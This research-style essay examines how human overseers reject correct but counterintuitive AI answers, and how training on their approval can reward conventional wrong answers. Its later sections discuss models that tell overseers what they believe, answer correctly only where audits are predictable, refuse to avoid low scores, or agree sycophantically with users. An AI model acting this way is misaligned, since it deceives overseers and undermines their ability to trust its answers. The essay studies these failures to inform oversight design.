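A commenter on the forum post *what was so great about move 37* explains that AlphaGo's move resembled a familiar one called a shoulder hit, but was farther from the edge of the board than usual. Quartz's *It's not a human move* reported that some people thought it must be a glitch. The forum commenter remembers the commentators first calling it a misclick, then saying they didn't understand it, then calling it a known bad move, and finally changing their minds, though this is one person's recollection and the real sequence may have been less tidy. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous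 October, told Google Arts & Culture that the move went "against all conventional teaching" and that no experienced player would have made it.

Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance that a human would play AlphaGo's move 37 at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo could estimate this because DeepMind had first trained it to predict the moves in records of human games. DeepMind then had it play against itself and rewarded it for winning. Without this second stage, AlphaGo would almost never have played move 37.

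Neither TD-Gammon nor AlphaGo learned from the approval of the people it surprised. If AlphaGo had been trained on the commentators' first reactions, it would have received a low score for move 37 and become less likely to play similar moves.

The experts changed their minds quickly. After the game, the American professional Michael Redmond praised AlphaGo's opening as beautiful and innovative, according to Google's match log, *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016). The Future of Life Institute's *the human dethroning continues* records that Lee told reporters he was "quite speechless" and had never felt ahead. Three days later, the Korean professional Song Taegon said players had begun to rethink moves they used to regard as bad.

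AlphaGo won the second game, but one win is weak evidence that move 37 was good. Another Korean professional, Yoo Changhyuk, blamed Lee's defeat on mistakes he made when short of time. AlphaGo's 4–1 win in the match is better evidence, but only that it played well in general.

Other moves in the same match show why the experts' first reaction was not foolish. In the fourth game, three days after move 37, Lee found a brilliant move 78, which Google also rated as a 1 in 10,000 choice for a human. AlphaGo answered it with a mistake and lost, so it would have been wrong to conclude from move 37 that AlphaGo's strange moves were always good. In the fifth game, AlphaGo's move 48 looked to Redmond like a similar mistake, while Google suggested that it might have been a creative new move. AlphaGo won that game, but the win didn't settle whether the move was a mistake.

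### What players learned afterwards

Go players accepted that the machines were right and also changed how they played. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using a program stronger than any human to estimate how good each move was. The quality of human play improved significantly after such programs appeared. Players also made previously unseen moves more often, and those moves were better than before. A player who memorised the program's openings would score well on move quality, so some of the improvement may be copying. But players were plainly willing to adopt moves that their teachers would have corrected.

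In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn an unfamiliar idea and use it in new positions. AlphaZero is a later DeepMind program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. The researchers searched its internal calculations for concepts that were rare in human games and that another AI system could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then did better on new positions of the same kind. Four players are too few to measure the improvement precisely, and grandmasters, who have good reason to respect AlphaZero, may be more willing than most people to learn from it.

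Erdős accepted the Monty Hall answer after a simulation but wasn't satisfied until someone explained it. The grandmasters had only examples, with no explanation in words, but still learned something they could use.

### The answer key was wrong

Games are unusual in having a clear winner. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the work of an overseer, who has to mark an answer right or wrong. The researchers collected 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems and their solutions from specialists. A world expert in the right area could typically solve one in about a day or less. The researchers converted the answers to numbers that would be hard to guess and gave the problems to five AI systems.

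The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 when it had access to the internet, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. It first appeared to have done worse, because several more of its answers did not match the specialists' solutions. The researchers checked these answers and consulted the specialists, who found subtle errors in their own work. After the specialists corrected the errors, GPT-6 Astra's answer was right in every such case. The other systems also failed the one problem it missed, whose solution depends partly on a play on the terms in the question.

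All but one of the disagreements between GPT-6 Astra and the specialists in this test ended in the AI system's favour. Chandra and colleagues don't give the number of corrected solutions, so readers can't calculate the specialists' error rate. But if a developer had used the original solutions to train the system, training would have penalised it for correct answers.

The specialists did not expect these answers, but probably did not find them counterintuitive, since a number slightly different from the expected one does not usually look absurd. They thought the answers were wrong because they had done the calculation themselves, so they could check by repeating it. Their minds would have been harder to change if they had objected because of a general belief about physics rather than a particular calculation.

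Researchers who recheck only the answers that differ from the answer key can miss errors that the system and the key share, just as Mahoney's reviewers missed a typing error when they liked the results. The risk here is small, because two independent mistakes will rarely produce the same unguessable number. AI systems also make false rejections. GPT-6 Astra, without internet access, dismissed two solvable problems as impossible.

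### How often do experts overrule correct advice?

In an experiment on breast cancer screening, radiologists disagreed with correct advice about one time in five. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a category that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested, but the researchers had deliberately made some of these suggestions wrong. The table gives the percentage of mammograms that the radiologists categorized correctly.

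| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 80 | 20 |
| Moderately experienced | 81 | 25 |
| Very experienced | 82 | 45 |

Even the very experienced radiologists got 18% of the images wrong when shown the right answer. But wrong suggestions caused far more errors. Experience mainly helped people resist wrong suggestions and made almost no difference to how often they rejected correct ones.

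Radiologists find it hard to give an AI system's prediction the right weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) compared how radiologists revised their estimates after seeing an AI prediction with how an ideal reasoner would have revised them. The radiologists gave the prediction too little weight relative to their own information. They also treated it as independent of their own opinion, although both came largely from the same X-ray. As a result, the predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses.

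When judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, an algorithm may make a recommendation based on the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court or commit another crime. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined what happened when judges overrode the algorithm. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so to make a fair comparison they used the nearly random assignment of cases to more and less lenient judges. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that it lacked and reacted less to dramatic events.

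Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found something similar at 15 companies hiring for low-skilled service jobs. The companies introduced a test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still choose a yellow applicant over a green one. Workers hired after this change stayed about 15% longer. Managers who made more exceptions to the ratings hired workers who left sooner.

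The bail and hiring studies measure whether overruling the advice made decisions better or worse on average. They don't give the share of correct recommendations that people rejected, and it may be impossible to know whether a particular recommendation was correct.

None of the four studies recorded whether the advice was counterintuitive. A judge might override a low risk score because it seems absurd, because the defendant said something alarming in court, or because detaining people is politically safer. The successful 10% of judges show that an override can come from real knowledge. To estimate fairly how often experts reject advice because they disbelieve it, researchers would need to ask them what they think before showing them the advice.

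### Too much trust and too little

In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, one on contract law, one on evidence law, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then questioned an AI system for as long as they liked, and then gave their final estimates. The researchers chose the questions so that the system's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four, but told participants only that the system was right most of the time.

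Participants' accuracy rose from 55%, barely better than guessing, to 71%. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the system's direct answer. The published figures are enough to work out where they gained and lost accuracy, counting an answer as right if the participant gave it a probability above 50%.

| | Participant ended up right | Participant ended up wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System's direct answer was right (576 cases) | about 473 (82%) | about 103 (18%) |
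| System's direct answer was wrong (192 cases) | 72 (37.5%) | 120 (62.5%) |

Participants lost about 103 right answers and gained 72 by departing from the system's direct answers. They accepted wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they rejected right ones. They still lost more right answers than they gained because the system was right much more often than it was wrong.

Not all of the 103 errors were true rejections, because the system sometimes changed its answer during the conversation. In 20 of the 72 cases where participants corrected it, the system had given arguments for the right answer when they asked. In another 40, participants had noticed contradictions in its replies, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Most successful corrections therefore came from the conversation, and only one of the 72 participants reported having known the answer already.

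Most participants began with little idea of the answer, so most of the system's answers can't have been counterintuitive to them. The 18% error rate is therefore a poor estimate of how often people reject an answer they firmly disbelieve. The syllogism experiments suggest the true rate would be higher.

Recchia and colleagues also showed half of the participants an argument for each of the two answers before the conversation. This made them more cautious. The odds they gave to the system's answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold for the others, and they were more accurate when the system was wrong. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, which was not a statistically significant difference. Later experiments on debate test more directly whether hearing both sides helps judges who start with strong beliefs.

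The second experiment gave 106 freelancers better tools for checking. Each answered 48 questions from similar fields over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer from a stronger AI system, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received a list of questions to look into, written by the same system.

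Doing research made participants more confident in the system's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. This was true even of the later participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. A wrong answer about surgery can contain many true statements about anatomy, and a search will confirm them. The list of questions didn't help. The group that received it scored 73%, and the other group scored 74%.

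A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing the AI system's answers, and scored 73% on average. Their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who saw the answers. Two scored about 90% and 88%, better than anyone who saw the answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group was small and not randomly assigned, but the pattern suggests that seeing the system's answers moved both stronger and weaker participants towards its accuracy of 75%.

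### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

People in these experiments mostly trusted the machine when they had no opinion of their own, but the experiments don't show what people do when they think they know the answer. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could question an AI system answered factual exam questions more accurately than either the people or the system did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and inferred that this may be because participants answered questions themselves when they thought they knew the answer, and otherwise accepted the system's answer.

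Their evidence is that participants had longer conversations on questions they got wrong, averaging 5.6 messages, compared with 4.5 on questions they got right. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people may have longer conversations about harder questions. The pattern did not appear in a reading comprehension task, where participants could check the system's claims against a text.

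Suppose an overseer follows this rule and feels sure of the answer to a share *k* of the questions. The overseer is right on those questions with probability *s* and accepts the machine's answers on the rest, which are right with probability *m*. The overseer's overall accuracy is then *ks* + (1 − *k*)*m*. If the machine is equally accurate on all questions, following the rule beats accepting all the machine's answers only when *s* is greater than *m*.

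For example, an overseer might feel sure about 40% of questions and be right on 90% of those. Each question has two possible answers, and the machine's errors are independent of the overseer's. The table shows how rejections, as percentages of all questions, change as the machine improves.

| Machine's accuracy | Overseer's accuracy using the rule | Justified rejections | False rejections | Machine is right when the two disagree |
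| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% | 81% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 25% |
| 95% | 93% | 1.8% | 3.8% | 68% |
| 100% | 96% | 0% | 4.0% | 100% |

With the weakest machine, the rule raises accuracy from 75% to 81%. With a machine that is right 95% of the time, the rule lowers accuracy, because false rejections outnumber justified ones by about two to one. Even with a perfect machine, the overseer is wrong on 4% of questions, because the rule rejects every correct answer that the overseer feels sure is false.

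Vos Savant's critics felt sure of their answer, so under this rule they would have had no reason to defer to her. A vote among them would not have helped either, because they had made the same error.

A more careful overseer would treat the disagreement as evidence. Someone who is right 90% of the time when sure should become less sure on learning that a machine with a 95% record disagrees. In the example, the machine is right in 68% of those disagreements. To weigh a disagreement this way, the overseer needs to know the machine's accuracy on questions of that kind, and TD-Gammon shows how much that accuracy can differ from the machine's overall record.

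Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments that combined people and AI systems. When people were better at a task than the AI system, the combination usually beat both, but when the system was better, the combination usually did worse than the system alone.

### Does an AI label count against a sound argument?

Some people might reject a correct conclusion because they distrust machines in general, whatever the conclusion is. They could mark down a good argument just because it has an AI label. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested this with 505 people in the United States and found no sign of it.

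Each participant rated the logic of 32 comments on news stories on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a common fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be good because it is traditional. The researchers told one group that a human had written the comments, a second that an AI system had, a third that a human had led the writing with an AI system's help, and a fourth that an AI system had led with a human's help. A fifth group saw no label. All five groups read comments from the same collection, which people had written with AI help.

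Participants rated the sound comments much the same whatever the label, with an average of 3.8. The labels mattered only for the fallacies:

| Label | Average rating of comments with a fallacy |
| --- | --- |
| No label | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

The two human labels made people far more lenient towards bad arguments, while the AI label did not make them harsher than they were with no label. People who saw a human label also finished in about 25 minutes, compared with 28 for everyone else, which suggests that they read less critically. An overseer who knows that an answer came from an AI system may therefore be better at spotting a fallacy than one who thinks a person wrote it, and no worse at recognising a sound argument.

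This result covers only arguments that people had little reason to resist, since Nahar and colleagues chose neutral topics and screened out political or emotional comments. An AI label might still matter when the conclusion is counterintuitive, because a reader who already suspects an error can easily blame the machine, as some people did when they thought AlphaGo's move 37 was a glitch. Testing this would require giving people the same counterintuitive conclusions under different labels.

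## What does a system learn when believable conclusions are rewarded?

If overseers accept a flawed argument for the conventional answer more often than a sound argument for a surprising truth, training pushes the system towards the wrong answer, even when it could have given the right one.

### Acceptance rates as rewards

Suppose a system gets one point when an overseer accepts its answer and none otherwise, and overseers accept arguments at the same rates as the students in Experiment 3 of Evans and colleagues' syllogism study. The system would average 0.91 points for a valid argument with a believable conclusion, 0.53 for a valid argument with a counterintuitive conclusion, and 0.67 for an invalid argument with a believable conclusion.

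Suppose also that the true answer is counterintuitive on 10% of questions and believable on the rest. The table compares two policies, or rules for choosing answers. One always gives the correct answer with a valid argument. The other always gives the conventional answer, using a valid argument when that answer is correct and a flawed one when it isn't.

| Policy | Truth is believable (90% of questions) | Truth is counterintuitive (10%) | Average reward |
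| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always correct | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.872 |
| Always conventional | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.886 |

The conventional policy earns more, although it is wrong on a tenth of the questions.

A developer could easily miss this. Distinguishing a difference of 0.014 from chance would take more than 4,000 verdicts on each policy, and the developer would then see a better score for the worse policy. The training algorithm can detect the difference more easily because it can compare different answers to the same question, and on each counterintuitive question the gap is 0.14. If such questions were rarer, the system would learn the wrong answers more slowly, but those answers would still earn more reward.

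This reward still encourages the system to argue well on the 90% of questions where the truth is believable, because a policy that gave flawed arguments for conventional answers on every question would average only 0.67. The system's good work on those questions could make its answers on the other 10% look more trustworthy.

### How many audits would make correctness pay?

Suppose an auditor checks a share *a* of the answers to counterintuitive questions against the truth, scoring correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0. The expected reward is then 0.53(1 − *a*) + *a* for the correct answer and 0.67(1 − *a*) for the conventional one. The correct answer has the higher expected reward once *a* exceeds 0.14/1.14, or about 12%.

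In general, if the conventional answer leads by *g* without audits, the threshold is *g*/(1 + *g*). It varies a lot between experiments:

| Source of the acceptance rates | Correct, counterintuitive | Wrong, conventional | Audits needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evans and colleagues, Experiment 1 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 32% |
| Evans and colleagues, Experiment 2 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 4% |
| Evans and colleagues, Experiment 3 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 12% |
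| Quayle and Ball, 1997 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 2% |
| Stephens and colleagues, same people judging both kinds | 0.71 | 0.56 | none |

The example is based on students judging syllogisms, so it shows whether disbelief raises or lowers the reward, but not by how much. In all five experiments, a valid argument earned less reward when people disbelieved its conclusion. But the wrong answer earns more than the correct one only if the flawed argument for it is persuasive enough, which it wasn't in the experiment by Stephens and colleagues.

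The 12% threshold applies to counterintuitive questions. An auditor who could identify them would need to check only 1.2% of all questions, while one who couldn't would have to check a random 12% of all questions. A developer can also lower the threshold by giving audits more weight. If each audited answer counts ten times as much as an ordinary verdict, the threshold falls to 0.14/10.14, or about 1.4%.

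These figures assume that the system can't predict which answers an auditor will check. If it can, it earns the most reward by giving correct answers to the questions it expects to be checked and conventional answers to the rest. Audits are likely to be predictable if they cluster in fields such as mathematics, where the truth is relatively easy to establish.

### What if the auditors share the disbelief?

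An auditor who relies on the same intuition as the overseers will sometimes give the point to the wrong answer. If this happens in a share *w* of audits, the threshold becomes 0.14/(1.14 − 2*w*). It rises to 19% when auditors are wrong a fifth of the time and 41% when they are wrong two fifths of the time. When they are wrong half the time, no number of audits is enough.

If worse auditors were wrong 65% of the time, as the letters to vos Savant from universities were, the conventional answer would lead by 0.30 on audited questions, compared with 0.14 on unaudited ones, so each audit would reinforce the error it was supposed to correct. Auditing this kind of question requires a test that doesn't depend on the auditor's intuition, such as playing the game 400 times.

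### A preference for typical text

Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, model what happens when a reward model predicts the preferences of people who like typical text. They write the score of an answer *y* as

*r*(*y*) = *u*(*y*) + *α* log *p*(*y*) + *ε*

Here *u*(*y*) is the answer's true usefulness, and *p*(*y*) is the probability that the base model, the model before training on human preferences, would give this answer to the question. The base model has learned to predict huge amounts of text, so its probabilities roughly measure how typical an answer is. *α* sets how much raters care about typicality, and *ε* is noise that is the same for every answer to a given question. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so when *α* is positive, unusual answers lose points however useful they are.

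Developers don't usually train a model to maximise the score alone, because it might then drift into strange text that happens to score well. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. If *q*(*y*) is the trained model's probability of giving answer *y*, training maximises the average over the trained model's answers of

*r*(*y*) − *β* log(*q*(*y*)/*p*(*y*))

The average of the logarithm is called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise. *β* sets how strongly the penalty keeps the trained model close to the base model.

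Since *r*(*y*) = *β* log e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*), the expression above equals −*β* log[*q*(*y*) / (*p*(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*))]. Dividing each product *p*(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*) by *Z*, the sum of these products over all answers, gives probabilities that add up to 1. The quantity to maximise is then a constant minus *β* times the KL divergence between *q* and those probabilities. It is largest when the divergence is zero, so the best policy has *q*(*y*) proportional to *p*(*y*) e^(*r*(*y*)/*β*).

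Substituting the formula for the score turns *α* log *p*(*y*) into an extra factor of *p*(*y*)^(*α*/*β*). The noise *ε* multiplies every answer by the same amount and cancels, leaving

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*)^*γ* e^(*u*(*y*)/*β*), where *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*

If raters don't care about typicality, *γ* is 1 and only usefulness changes the base model's probabilities. If they prefer typical answers, *γ* is greater than 1 and common answers become even more common. For example, two equally useful answers with odds of 9 to 1 in the base model will have odds of 81 to 1 if *γ* is 2.

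The same effect can suppress a correct answer. Suppose a base model answers the Monty Hall problem with "it makes no difference" 90% of the time and "switch", the correct answer, 10% of the time, and that the correct answer is more useful by 1 point. The table shows how often the trained model answers correctly.

| Penalty for leaving the base model | Raters ignore typicality (*α* = 0) | Raters prefer typical text (*α* = 0.5) |
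| --- | --- | --- |
| Strong (*β* = 1) | 23% | 9% |
| Moderate (*β* = 0.5) | 45% | 8% |
| Weak (*β* = 0.1) | 99.96% | 4% |

A weaker penalty lets the model move further towards the truth if raters are unbiased, but further away if they are biased, because the wrong answer then has the higher total score. The preference for typical text gives the wrong answer 0.5 × log 9, or about 1.1 points, while the correct answer gets 1 point for being right. If being right were worth 2 points, training would favour the correct answer despite the bias.

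### Do raters prefer typical text?

Zhang and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer, a collection of AI answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness rating. To measure typicality, they computed each answer's average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They measured how well the difference in typicality predicted which answer people had rated more helpful.

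The estimates of *α* were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a standard error of about 0.07, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance. An answer's odds of getting the higher rating were 1.4 to 1.5 times as great when it was one standard deviation more typical than the other answer. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness gave somewhat smaller estimates, 0.46 and 0.49.

This is good evidence that typical answers get higher ratings, but it doesn't establish that people like them because they are typical. Improbable answers may get lower ratings because they are badly written. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that text sampled to be improbable is often defective, so a test of people's taste for novelty has to hold quality fixed. Matching answers on correctness only partly controls for quality, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity.

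The test also measures a preference for typical wording rather than for believable conclusions, and a counterintuitive answer can use typical wording. Belief bias would probably show up in the correctness ratings, since a rater who disbelieves a true answer will mark it as incorrect. The test compares only answers with equal correctness ratings, so it excludes most of the bias's effect.

The value 0.57 also can't be used directly in the formula for *γ*. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, which is much more negative for a long text.

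Training can also make a model's answers more varied. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, trained four models to imitate survey responses and human solutions to programming problems. Some models started out less varied than the human data and others more varied, but with enough examples both kinds moved towards the human level. The models learned from examples rather than raters' preferences, so the result doesn't contradict the formula. It suggests that training on examples could avoid the extra factor, but a model that imitates people will also repeat their mistakes about as often as they make them.

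### When does training amplify a bias?

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. The mathematics applies to any unwanted kind of answer, including conventional but wrong ones.

Suppose a base model gives a wrong answer with probability *p*, and wrong answers score *g* points more on average than correct ones. After a small amount of training, the probability of a wrong answer rises by approximately *p*(1 − *p*)*g*/*β*. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when the base model gives wrong answers half the time, but only about 0.01 when it gives them 1% of the time. A biased reward therefore increases wrong answers most when the base model gives correct and wrong answers about equally often. The effect of stronger training is harder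 to predict from average scores, because a few wrong answers with extremely high scores can outweigh many ordinary ones.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models for this bias, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, then scored them with the reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average.

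The user supplied the false belief in these questions, so a rater who didn't share it could still favour agreement out of politeness. Shapira and colleagues also discuss raters who prefer responses that match their own beliefs. They conjecture that this effect is strongest when the same person writes the question and rates the responses, and that a separate rater would weaken it. A separate rater should help with one person's misconception, but not with a systematic error.

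They also propose subtracting points from responses that agree with a false belief, and calculate the smallest deduction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. This works only if the developer knows which beliefs are false. Before anyone had checked the Monty Hall answer, a developer who thought the two doors were equally good might have deducted points from responses that correctly recommended switching, or deducted none.

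A reward model can also exaggerate raters' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how strongly certain response features predict human choices with how strongly they predict a reward model's. It warns that a slight tendency in the training data can become much stronger in the model.

A system that gets low rewards for surprising truths could change its behaviour in at least three ways. It could tell overseers what they already believe, avoid subjects where the truth would surprise them, or explain surprising truths better.

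### Stating what overseers believe

Economists studied this incentive in companies before anyone trained AI systems on human judgements. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to conform to their supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective judgement.

*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives a simple version of the model. A boss has a rough estimate of some number, and an employee can work to produce a better one. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can reward the employee only for coming close to the boss's own estimate. Working hard on the problem helps the employee earn the reward, because both estimates then tend to be near the truth. But finding out what the boss thinks helps more, and it gives the boss no new information. Comparing employees with each other creates the same problem,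 since each can try to guess what the others will say.

In this model, the boss should hide the estimate until the employee has finished. A developer can't easily hide people's beliefs from an AI system, because the system learns them from the text and verdicts it trains on. Prendergast also found that a company may do better to give up incentive pay to keep its workers honest, even though they then work less hard.

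In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for idealised AI systems that earn as much reward as possible in every situation, including ones that differ from their training. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every such system will give the answers the evaluator believes instead of honest ones, which the paper defines as the answers the system considers most probable.

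Belief bias follows this kind of pattern, since knowing which conclusions people disbelieve helps predict which correct answers they will reject. Random mistakes would do less harm because the system couldn't anticipate them. Real systems fall short of the ideal in the theorem, so they may only partly learn an evaluator's mistakes.

Perfect feedback during training would not guarantee honesty either. Friedl and colleagues describe a system that learns to say whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which happen to be right. "Say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" fit these labels equally well. The two rules give different answers only later, on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to find. Friedl and colleagues prove that if nothing else in the training method favors one rule over the other, it may produce a system that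 follows the engineer. They don't estimate how likely this is. Auditing above the threshold therefore ensures that correct answers are better rewarded on the questions people can check, but it doesn't determine what the system will do on the rest.

### Avoiding surprising topics

A system can also avoid a low score by declining to answer. Suppose overseers and auditors both accept a polite refusal 60% of the time. With the rates from Experiment 3, a refusal earns less than the conventional answer when there are no audits. But audits reduce the reward for the conventional answer, and when they cover between about 10% and 15% of counterintuitive questions, a refusal earns more than either answer. A developer who adds a few audits to discourage wrong answers could therefore encourage refusals instead. Scoring refusals more harshly would prevent this, but it would also penalize the system for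 saying that it doesn't know.

Training has made some models evasive on sensitive subjects. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness could produce models that were extremely avoidant or models that almost always tried to engage. A follow-up, *Constitutional AI* (2022), describes earlier models that often gave canned replies such as "I can't answer that". Its new models, trained with AI feedback about harm instead of human feedback, were virtually never evasive. Developers can therefore change this kind of evasion by changing the training signal.

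A more recent study, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), ranked the kinds of question that 20 models prefer to answer and found that they strongly avoided questions labelled high for "uncomfortable truth". This is only indirect evidence about counterintuitive conclusions, because everybody may already believe an uncomfortable truth. The models also disagreed moderately about how to label the questions.

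### Explaining surprising truths better

At best, the system keeps giving the correct answer and finds an explanation that overseers accept. In Experiment 3, making an argument valid raised acceptance of its conclusion more when people disbelieved that conclusion, so a valid argument helps the system more when its conclusion is surprising.

In that example, a better explanation would have to raise acceptance of the correct answer from 53% to more than 67% to beat the conventional one. But training can also improve flawed arguments. If the system learned to write ones that overseers couldn't tell from valid arguments, the reward for the conventional answer could reach 0.91. A correct explanation could then compete only by making its conclusion nearly as believable.

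One very good explanation can be enough to make the reward favour a correct but counterintuitive answer. Shapira and colleagues show that when a reward model learns from pairwise choices, the result depends on the average of the log-odds, not on how many comparisons each side wins. Suppose a system has ten explanations of a correct answer, and that 60% of raters prefer the conventional answer to each of the first nine, while 99% prefer the tenth explanation to the conventional answer. The average log-odds then slightly favour the correct answer, even though it lost nine of the ten comparisons. Training would also make the tenth explanation more common, provided the system had already found it.

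Developers can reward clear explanations directly. In a prover–verifier game, a prover model writes solutions that a weaker verifier model must check. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Kirchner and colleagues, who found that this training also made solutions easier for people to check when they had little time.

Rewarding a single model for being both correct and easy to check can make it less accurate, an effect called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) splits the task between two models. One solves the problem, and the other learns to translate the finished solution into a form that is easier to verify. Because the answer is fixed before translation starts, the reward for being easy to check can't change it. The explanations improved without any loss of accuracy, but the paper leaves measuring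 how much they help people to future work.

A developer can't tell from the average score which of these behaviours a system has learned. If its reward on counterintuitive questions rises from 0.53 to 0.67, it may be explaining the truth better, or it may have switched to the conventional answer.

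## Do trained models in fact adopt their overseers' beliefs?

Trained models adopt some of their overseers' beliefs. Language models often agree with a false belief that a user has stated, and the human preferences they train on slightly reward this. But strong models trained on a weaker supervisor's labels usually become more accurate than the supervisor, which they couldn't do if they copied every mistake. They copy many more mistakes when the mistakes are easy to predict, as they probably are when overseers all disbelieve the same conclusion.

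### Agreeing with the user

Most of the evidence concerns sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five AI assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer at the start, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Meta's Llama 2 and the smallest in OpenAI's GPT-4. When the user attributed a poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error, although they could name the right poet when asked.

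Later models do this too. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of seven model families, in which a simple statement such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. Models that don't agree outright may still fail to correct the user clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that they respond ambiguously to factual errors, and describes the phrases that push back as hard to find.

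Because users are often right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model endorses a claim it should have corrected or qualified. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation that revealed someone's character and views also raised it, even when that person was not the user. A long neutral text lowered it slightly, so the extra length did not cause the increases.

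These sycophancy tests would miss a belief that a model had absorbed from its overseers, because they check whether the model's answer moves towards a belief stated in the prompt. A model that had learned to say the two remaining doors in the Monty Hall problem are equally good would say so whatever the user thought, and the test would record no sycophancy.

### What do raters reward?

The verdicts themselves give more direct evidence. Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preferences published by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then predicted people's choices with the formula

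P(person prefers A) = σ(*α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + … )

Here *φ* is 1 if response A has more of a feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal. Each *α* is the weight of a feature, and σ turns the total into a probability. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices not used to fit it. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised the probability.

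Bhattacharjee and colleagues rechecked this with three preference datasets. An AI grader scored how far each response endorsed the user's claim. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
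| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

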